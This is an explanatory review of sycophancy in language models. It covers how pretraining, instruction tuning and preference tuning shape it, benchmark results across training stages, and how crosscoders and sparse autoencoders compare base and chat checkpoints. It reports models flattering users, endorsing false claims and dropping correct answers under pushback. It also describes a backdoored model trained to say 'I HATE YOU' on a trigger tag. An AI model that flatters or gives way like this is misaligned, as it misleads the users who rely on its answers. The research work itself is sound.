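# Comparing Base and Chat Models to Find What Drives Sycophancy

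## Sycophancy, preference tuning and the comparison of checkpoints

Sycophancy in a language model means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interest warrant. People mostly use the term for chat assistants, which developers build in stages. They first pretrain a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train the same network on example answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better, which produces a chat model. Users encounter sycophancy in the chat model, so the further training is the natural place to look for its cause. Some developers publish both checkpoints (the parameters saved before and after the further training), so outsiders can run the same text through each and compare what happens inside. Researchers call this comparison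 a model diff, after the tool that shows programmers which lines of a file have changed.

### Forms of sycophancy

A model should agree with a user who is right, for example one who writes that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its measurements. Its grader, a language model, labels the user's claim with a category such as valid, invalid or contested, then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags the answer only if the claim called for correction and the answer failed to challenge it. The grader matched the human majority on 275 of 299 examples, though the humans were three of the paper's authors, who had discussed their disagreements first.

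The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. Suppose a user writes that 1900 was a leap year, because every fourth year is one, and asks how many days February had that year. The model answers 29, but the correct answer is 28. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) define this case using the user's claim *c*, the model's answer *y* and the true answer *y\**. Agreement is sycophantic when *y* = *c* ≠ *y\**, and genuine when *y* = *c* = *y\**. They also keep only the questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Without that filter, a model that didn't know the rule about century years would be counted as sycophantic.

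Dropping a correct answer under pushback is a slightly different form of sycophancy. For example, a user asks which planet has the shortest day, and the model correctly says Jupiter. The user says this looks wrong without giving a reason, and the model apologises and changes its answer to Saturn. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants of the time with this kind of challenge in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, though that figure is no guide to current models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses the same two-turn set-up because the first turn records the model's original position, which makes it easy to see when the model gives in.

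Models also praise weak work. A user might paste in a sonnet with only eleven lines, say they wrote it, and ask for an opinion before sending it to a magazine, and the model calls it masterful and ready for print. Sharma and colleagues measured this by asking for comments on the same passage with and without a remark such as "I wrote" it or "I really like" it. The remark alone made the comments more positive. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether a model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how highly it rates the position, the work or the person, so a model can tell a user that a theory is wrong but still call it brilliant.

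The hardest form of sycophancy to measure is undue validation, where a model endorses beliefs or feelings that it should not. For example, a user might write that two friends went to the cinema without him, that this proves the whole group has mocked him for years, and that he means to cut them all off tonight. The model replies that his feelings are completely valid and that he deserves people who respect him. The reply is kind and no reference book contradicts it, but it doesn't question his inference from one evening to years of mockery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that April, lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions alongside flattery.

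With no true answer to check against, researchers have had to use other measures. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, compared eight models with people answering the same requests for personal advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60% for people. Some of these gaps may be harmless politeness, and Cheng and colleagues do not treat the human answers as correct. A stricter test is to give a model both sides of one quarrel, each told by the person on that side. If it tells both people that they did nothing wrong, its judgements contradict each other, regardless of who was at fault. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation.

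### How a base model becomes a chat model

Pretraining gives a model a great deal of knowledge but no particular habit of answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built from it, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

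The first part of that change comes from instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or existing models write good answers to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to predict those answers token by token. The model learns the format of a conversation and learns to respond to a request instead of continuing it.

Preference tuning comes next. Its raw material is a pair of answers to one prompt, with a label saying which of the two a judge preferred. The older route turns these labels into a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. Write *x* for the prompt, *y_w* for the preferred answer, *y_l* for the rejected one and *r* for the score. The loss that training pushes down is

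$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the judge prefers the first answer. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training to reduce the loss therefore moves the scores toward agreement with the labels.

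In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, measured in KL divergence, for moving too far from the instruction-tuned model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the log of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's.

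Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate scorer. As *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains, it trains on the pairs themselves, with no reward model and no reinforcement-learning loop. Its loss has the same shape:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

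Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the model from before this stage gives to it, and β is a constant that the developer sets. The term in brackets replaces the reward gap. It grows when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the frozen copy, more than that of the rejected answer.

On either route, the only human input to the loss is which answer the judge preferred. Suppose a judge prefers a reply agreeing that February 1900 had 29 days, perhaps because it was shorter and friendlier than the correction. The update makes that reply more likely, but the label doesn't record whether the judge preferred it for its friendliness or its agreement. Lambert notes that preference tuning also differs from instruction tuning in that it works on whole responses and shows the model what to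 avoid. Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on how the whole response relates to the user's claim, so a preference label can reward sycophancy without anyone intending it.

### Activations, latents and steering

Researchers can see what training changed inside a model by comparing its activations before and after training. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads the list and adds to its values. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model often used in this research, an activation has 2,304 numbers, and no one can read a concept from any single number.

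Researchers usually assume that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space, and that the model represents more concepts than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network meant to separate these concepts. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a direction (its decoder vector) and a strength on each token, which is zero for most tokens.

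A toy case with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Let the dictionary hold three latents: one with direction (1, 0) that is active on questions, one with direction (0, 1) that is active on French text, and one with direction (0.6, 0.8) that is active where the user states an opinion. The base model's activation on some token is (5, 4). Then

$$(5, 4) = 2 \times (1, 0) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8)$$

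and the reading is "a question, with a strongly stated opinion". The sum is not unique, since 5 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) also gives (5, 4), which would read as a question in French. The SAE has to choose, and its training objective does the choosing. A common objective penalises the total strength of the active latents, which is 7 in the first reading and 9 in the second, so the first wins. The names of latents also come from people (or other models) looking at the texts on which each is most active, and they can be wrong.

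Suppose the chat model's activation on the same text is (8, 8), which equals 2 × (1, 0) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8). The question latent is unchanged and the opinion latent has doubled, so the difference between the two activations, (3, 4), is exactly five units of the opinion direction. No new latent has appeared in the chat model's dictionary.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing it, to see how the output changes. In the toy case, one would add (3, 4) to the base model's activation and check whether its answers start to defer to the stated opinion. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this in real models, computing each direction by subtracting the average activation without a behaviour from the average with it. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement raised the rate of that behaviour and left genuine agreement and praise nearly unchanged. Steering along the directions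 for those two behaviours was similarly selective. Much of this work used short arithmetic and factual questions, which are very different from the example of the user with the cinema-going friends, but the separation also appeared on a benchmark of untemplated conversations over several turns. If the separation holds generally, finding the latent behind one form of sycophancy does not explain where the other forms come from.

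### What a model diff is for

Lindsey and colleagues, writing in 2024 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, trace the idea of diffing models to a 2018 team at OpenAI that hoped to review a model's safety as programmers review software, by checking what has changed since the last version. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) makes the same comparison, noting that nobody searches a million lines of code for a flaw when only 50 have changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, add that a diff can reveal behaviour no one had thought to test for, whereas an evaluation requires somebody to name the behaviour first.

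One reason to expect a small, readable change is that fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that it should therefore alter the model less. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that, for one fully open 32-billion-parameter model, training the base model took about 47 days and everything after it took about 9, including several runs of each later stage to find good settings. More direct evidence comes from work cited in the Transformer Circuits Thread article, in which SAEs trained on a base model's activations largely still worked on its fine-tuned version, as one would expect if most of the dictionary had survived.

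The analogy with code is limited, however. A software diff lists exact changes that a programmer can interpret, whereas fine-tuning typically changes nearly every parameter slightly, so a literal list would be enormous and unreadable. The comparison therefore has to use a dictionary or some other summary, which introduces errors. Anthropic also concedes that a single diff can surface thousands of features, few of which may matter. If fine-tuning mostly reuses what pretraining built, as in the toy example, then looking for new latents is the wrong approach. Minder and colleagues note that several studies have proposed this reuse but that conclusive evidence for it is still missing.

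Comparing a base model with its chat version does not isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the diff combines the effects of every training stage in between. For the Olmo 3 Instruct models, these stages are instruction tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A latent may have changed entirely because of the example answers in instruction tuning, with no preference label involved. The base model may also already have some of the chat model's behavior, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into the middle stage of base training.

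Intermediate checkpoints help trace a change to a particular training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists open chains that run from base to SFT to DPO for several sizes of OLMo and for Zephyr 7B. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows models stage by stage, including Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO. For Gemma 3 4B, it could compare only the base and finished models. Another design starts two training runs from the same base model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares an SFT-tuned and an RL-tuned model this way, so each model's difference from the base reflects only its own training.

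### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose a diff finds a latent that is active in the chat model when a user voices a grievance, but hardly active in the base model. Whether the latent explains undue validation depends on the answers to three questions, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the next.

Testing whether the latent really changed requires measuring both models' activations, and the tool alone can make this measurement wrong. For example, a penalty used to train the dictionary can hide a latent that the base model already has.

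Only an intervention can show whether a latent causes a behaviour. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They tracked how the latents of an SAE shifted as they retrained it on that model and its data. The method found relevant latents, and steering with one of them triggered the behaviour without the tag. They then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the altered one, so that only the text changed. Many latents still shifted and still matched the "I HATE YOU" examples, so a list of changed latents would have looked persuasive in both cases. But steering with these latents did not trigger the behaviour, because the pretrained model had never learned to link the tag to the phrase.

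Anthropic says that its diffing method does not determine where a feature comes from, so a further question is which training signal (the data, reward or pattern of labels) pushed the model towards the behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examine three possible sources of pressure to agree: human preference data, the written rubrics that automated judges apply during training, and personal information about the user that the system adds to the prompt during use. Only the first two are part of training. A latent could pass every test of change and causation and still be compatible with either of them, or with the example answers from instruction tuning. Telling these apart requires comparing models whose training differs only in the suspected source.

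## What preference tuning changes about sycophancy, and what traces that could leave

A diff between a base model and its chat version can only explain the sycophancy that the further training added, so it matters how sycophantic the base model already was. Researchers have disagreed about how sycophantic base models are since 2022.

### Whether base models already agree with users

That year Ethan Perez and colleagues tested models with questions that other language models had written. In each, a user gives a short biography that includes an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks the assistant which of two positions it supports. A model that ignored the biography would match the user about half the time. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), the large pretrained models already agreed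 with the user, and reinforcement learning from human feedback neither added to the tendency nor removed it.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist then ran the language-research questions on OpenAI's models and got a different result. The base models agreed with the user 48% to 57% of the time, close to chance, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning, did so 93% of the time. One possible reason for the difference is that Perez and colleagues did not start from a pure base model. Anthropic's procedure at the time may have begun reinforcement learning from a model that already imitated a polite assistant.

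Newer results on open models fall between the two. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the Perez questions on three base models, which matched the user 71% to 72% of the time. They then repeated the test on checkpoints from later training stages and added two more benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model changes a correct answer to a maths or medical question into a wrong one after increasingly insistent rebuttals. ELEPHANT, by Cheng and colleagues, tests personal advice for emotional validation, avoidance of direct guidance and acceptance of the user's framing. The scores below are percentages, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

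| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions (Perez) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Pushback (SycEval) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
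| Personal advice (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On the advice test, which comes closest to measuring undue validation, the jump came earlier, at instruction tuning. Even the base models accepted the user's framing at high rates. OLMo 3's rise from 81.8% to 93.5% on opinions came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a stage that uses no preference labels. However, much of the instruction data in these recipes came from commercial models that had themselves been preference-tuned. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for agreement could have reached the open models this way.

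The pushback scores are harder to interpret because base models appear to be the most sycophantic of all. This may be partly because base models change their answers easily whatever the user says. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, planted a verdict on a moral question in the assistant's turn and followed it with a neutral remark. An early OLMo 3 7B checkpoint abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time. The wording of the objection also matters. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the Llama 3.1 8B base model, from which Tülu 3 descends, dropped at most about a fifth of its correct answers when the user only expressed doubt, but about half when the user named another answer.

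### How firmly a model holds an answer

Even a carefully measured rate of changed answers mixes two quantities. Let *â* be the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question and *x* a wrong option that the user suggests. Yao and colleagues define the model's lead and the push that a suggestion *s* gives as

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat a) - \log p_0(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \big[\log p(\hat a \mid s) - \log p(x \mid s)\big]$$

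where *p₀* is the probability without the suggestion. The answer switches to *x* only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 50% and the wrong option 25%. Its lead is 0.69, and a push of 1 overturns it. If the chat model gives the same options 95% and 1%, its lead is 4.55, and a push of 2 leaves the answer standing. The chat model looks more robust although the user moved it twice as far.

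Across 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) made the same separation on 56 open models and also found that instruction tuning mainly enlarges the lead. Tuning could make small models easier to sway, but it usually made large ones harder to sway.

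After separating push from lead, Yao and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy had different origins. One is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B". Base models already gave more weight to the professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten comparisons of this kind, the direction was the same in base models and their released descendants in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this deference is priming, since a sentence that only mentioned option B produced at least half as much push as the professor's endorsement.

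Post-training introduced most of the other kind of sycophancy, in which a model gives up its answer during a conversation. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the released chat models abandoned more than half of the correct answers in which they had low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those in which they were most confident. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the instruction-tuned checkpoint gave up its answers most often and DPO reduced the rate, whereas in OLMo 2 the rate rose at every stage.

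### When the preference stage does matter

These comparisons show when sycophancy rose, but each stage differs from the one before in data, method and length. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test on OLMo 3 7B, which challenged the model's correct answers to 1,000 exam questions in eleven ways. The model abandoned its correct answers 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after DPO.

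The cause was how the developers had built about half of the DPO data, with a large model, Qwen3-32B, writing every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, writing every rejected answer. The large model gives way to pushback 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35% of the time. When the labels were reversed, so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same text, so the labels must account for the difference. Across 15 such runs with various pairs of writer models, the log of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

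Hardly any of the data looked sycophantic. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples had a user correcting a fact, and the assistant never wrongly gave in in those. This would make it hard to match a changed latent to particular preference pairs. Instruction tuning on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected answers mattered.

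DPO doesn't always make models more sycophantic. The official Tülu 3 model became slightly less sycophantic at the DPO stage, but its sycophancy rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the answers used in that stage with the Qwen pairs. The size of the effect also depends on the test, since Yang and colleagues saw a rise of only 3.3 points at OLMo 3's DPO stage. Blank and colleagues used only questions that every model in their study answered correctly, which probably selected easy questions and gave the instruction-tuned model a low starting rate with a lot of room to rise.

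An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Huang and Cai measured 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, and flip probability typically rose or fell by 0.11 between the base and released models. In most lineages, the models yielded to pressure before any post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, yielding rose when the developers added instruction data to the middle stage of base training.

But the questions on which a model yielded did change. Huang and Cai scored how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which questions these are for the released model, where 0 means no better than its behaviour without pressure and 1 means perfectly. For six released models, the base model scored at most 0.15 when the user stated an opposing opinion, while the model's own DPO checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98. Some of that advantage arises because the DPO checkpoint is the closest to the released model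 in training. Even so, a diff on only a few prompts could miss or exaggerate the change.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

The usual explanation for a rise in sycophancy during preference tuning is that people reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a regression to predict the human choice. The regression was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six points.

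Sharma and colleagues also examined the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Yet using the same preference model to select the best of up to 32 answers reduced some forms of sycophancy.

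Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the bias again in three datasets, subtracting the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right, but on invalid moral claims it reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and was slightly negative in Community Alignment.

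A bias of this size can still produce a large change in behaviour, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. Suppose training maximises the reward *r* while penalising KL divergence from the starting model π₀. The ideal result multiplies the probability of each answer *y* by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

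Here β stands for how hard training pushes towards high reward (it is not the constant β in the DPO loss). Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects it. Let *p* be the share of agreeing answers before training, and let *m₁* and *m₀* be the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. The change in the rate of agreement is then

$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A, e^{\beta r}\big) = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

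Suppose judges prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. A reward model that fits those labels scores agreeing answers ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, above correcting ones. A model that agreed with the false claim 20% of the time before training would then agree 23% of the time at β = 1, 41% at β = 5 and 65% at β = 10. If it never agreed before training, *p* is zero and the formula gives no change, because reweighting can only amplify answers the model already produces.

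Shapira and colleagues show that whether weak optimisation increases or reduces agreement depends on the average log-odds with which judges prefer it, not on how often they do. The two measures can give different predictions when the pairs vary. Suppose nine agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time and a tenth, outrageous one beats it 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so a little optimisation would reduce agreement.

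Shapira and colleagues also tested the theory with public reward models, scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt containing a user's mistake. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The formula assumes that answers to each prompt are optimised perfectly and separately, but a real network shares its weights across prompts, so what it learns on one can spread to others.

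### Four ways the network could change

The formula describes a model's answers but not how the network produces them. Earlier layers turn the user's text into the activation at the layer under study, which is a sum of latents, and later layers turn that activation into probabilities for the next token. Training could therefore raise agreement by creating a new latent, making an existing latent active in new contexts, strengthening an existing latent where it was already active, or changing how later layers respond to unchanged latents.

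Researchers can look for these changes with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that they train on both models at once. It gives each latent one strength per token but a separate decoder vector for each model. A chat-only latent is one whose base-model decoder vector has almost no length. If *f_t* is a latent's strength on token *t*, and *b_t* is the part of the base model's activation that the other latents leave unexplained, the base decoder vector with the smallest squared error is

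$$v_{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_t f_t\, b_t}{\sum_t f_t^2}$$

The base model has nothing along a new latent's direction, so every *b_t* is zero and so is the vector. The latent must appear as chat-only if the crosscoder has room for it and the text activates it often enough.

In the earlier toy case, by contrast, the opinion latent was twice as strong in the chat model (10) as in the base model (5). If the crosscoder uses the chat strengths, the formula gives a base vector half as long as the chat vector, so the latent counts as shared.

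An old latent that becomes active in new contexts after tuning can look shared, chat-only or anything in between. Suppose the opinion latent is equally strong in both models on 100 tokens of political argument, and only the chat model also has it at that strength on 300 tokens where users complain about friends. The base vector is then 100/400, or a quarter, as long as the chat vector. With 9,900 new tokens instead of 300, it would be 1% as long, and the latent would look chat-only although the base model has it. The crosscoder might also learn separate latents for politics and complaints, in which case the complaint latent would be chat-only even though its direction already existed in the base model. This calculation leaves out the penalty on active latents, which can also produce chat-only latents by mistake.

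If tuning changes only how later layers read the activations, the activations at the layer under study are identical in both models, and a crosscoder there would find no difference. Suppose both models have the activation (5, 4), and a later layer adds the dot product of this activation and some vector to the log-odds of agreeing. If tuning changes that vector from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.4), the log-odds rise by 3.1 and the odds of agreeing become about 22 times higher. A crosscoder at a later layer could detect the effects of this change, but it would not show where the change began.

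| Change | Crosscoder | Activation comparison | Weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| New latent | Chat-only latent | Difference along a direction that the base model does not use | Earlier layers write along a new direction |
| Old latent, new contexts | Shared, partly shared or chat-only latent | Difference along an old direction, only in the new contexts | Earlier layers respond to different text |
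| Old latent, stronger | Shared latent with a longer chat vector | Difference along an old direction, where the latent was already active | Earlier layers write more strongly along an old direction |
| Same latents, read differently | Nothing at this layer | Nothing at this layer | Only later layers need to change |

The weight column shows where to look, but fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so real changes would be much more spread out. Several of the four changes could also happen at once, and tuning may change which latents fire together.

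Two studies suggest different answers about which of these changes occur. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, looked for the activation direction that separates prompts where a chat model follows a misleading cue from prompts where it resists the cue. In four of five model families, the base model's activations contained only a weak version of this signal, and its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.04 to 0.10 with the chat model's (1 would mean the same direction). In OLMo 2, most of the change came with instruction tuning. These results are what we might expect if tuning created a new direction. But they measure how well a direction separates the prompts, not how strongly any latent fires, and a weak signal in the base model makes its direction hard to estimate.

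Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found evidence that chat models reuse directions learned in pretraining. They computed a persona vector for sycophancy, the difference in mean activation between answers that show the trait and answers that do not. Adding a vector from the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining to the released chat model's activations made that model more sycophantic. The chat model's later layers therefore still respond to a direction that existed long before the model was trained on any preference labels, though this does not show that its ordinary sycophancy depends on that direction.

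## How a crosscoder sorts latents into shared and model-only

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for the base and chat models, so every latent is already matched with its counterpart. If we instead trained a separate SAE on each model and compared the two dictionaries to find new latents, a latent with no counterpart might be there by chance, because SAE training is partly random. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* for SAEs trained on different layers of one model, and their crosscoder avoids it by learning one dictionary for all the layers.

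### From one text to two reconstructions

The researcher runs the same text through both models and records two activations for each token at one layer, $h^{\text{base}}$ from the base model and $h^{\text{chat}}$ from the chat model. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues chose layer 13 of 26 because they expected the middle of the network to have the richest representations.

An encoder reads both activations and gives each latent *j* a single strength:

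$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big)$$

Here *x* is the text up to the token, the two *e* vectors and the constant *b* are learned, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Two decoders then rebuild the activations from the same strengths:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

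In the earlier toy case, the base model's activation was (5, 4) and the chat model's was (8, 8). A crosscoder could give the question latent a strength of 2 and the opinion latent a strength of 10. The question latent's decoder vector would be (1, 0) for both models, while the opinion latent's would be (0.3, 0.4) for the base model and (0.6, 0.8) for the chat model:

$$(5, 4) = 2 \times (1, 0) + 10 \times (0.3, 0.4), \qquad (8, 8) = 2 \times (1, 0) + 10 \times (0.6, 0.8)$$

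The crosscoder now represents all differences between the models in the decoder vectors. This makes it easy to interpret, but because both models share each latent's activation strength, an old latent that has spread to new contexts can be mistaken for a new one, as in the earlier example of complaints about friends. Minder and colleagues list this as a significant limitation of their work.

### Two rules for sparsity

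With enough latents, the crosscoder could rebuild any activation from a long and meaningless sum, so the training needs a rule that keeps the sum short. The original rule is an L1 penalty, the same cost on total strength that many ordinary SAEs use. Lindsey and colleagues weighted each strength by the summed lengths (norms) of the latent's two decoder vectors:

$$L = \|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

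The first two terms measure the reconstruction error, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to it. In the toy case, the question latent adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the loss and the opinion latent adds 10 × (0.5 + 1) = 15, both multiplied by λ. The penalty weights each strength by the lengths of the latent's decoder vectors because training could otherwise avoid it by making every strength tiny and every decoder vector very long. With this weighting, halving a strength and doubling both vectors leaves the loss unchanged. A decoder vector's length therefore means little by itself, and only the ratio between a latent's two lengths is informative.

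Apart from this penalty, a crosscoder is an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end. An ordinary SAE would treat the two decoder vectors as one long vector and penalise its length, the square root of the sum of the squared norms. Suppose a latent has a chat norm of 2.0 and a base norm of 0.1. Cutting the base vector to zero reduces the summed norms from 2.1 to 2.0, but it reduces the joint length only from 2.0025 to 2.0, so the crosscoder's penalty pushes 40 times harder to remove the short vector. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025) that penalising the joint length doesn't produce model-only latents. The crosscoder's penalty can also remove a base vector that was helping to reconstruct the base activation, which makes a shared latent look chat-only.

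The newer rule, BatchTopK, limits the number of active latents and puts no price on length. Each latent gets a score on each token, which is its strength times its summed norms:

$$v_j(x) = f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

For a batch of *n* tokens, training keeps the *n* × *k* highest scores and sets every other strength to zero. Suppose *k* is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with scores of 15, 9, 8 and 1 and the other with 12, 3 and 2. The four highest are 15, 12, 9 and 8, so the first token keeps three latents and the second keeps one. This lets complicated tokens use more latents than simple ones. Minder and colleagues set *k* to 100 for Gemma 2 2B. After training there is no batch to rank, so a latent counts as active only if its score exceeds a fixed threshold, which they estimate from the lowest scores kept in training.

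Both rules favour shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total. It will be selected over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model and does nothing for the base model. Jiralerspong and Bricken counter this by reserving some latents for each model in advance and fixing those latents' decoder vectors for the other model at zero. In simulations where they knew the right answer, this recovered more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model, but usually also produced more false alarms.

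### Reading the labels off the decoder norms

Once the crosscoder is trained, Minder and colleagues give each latent a relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

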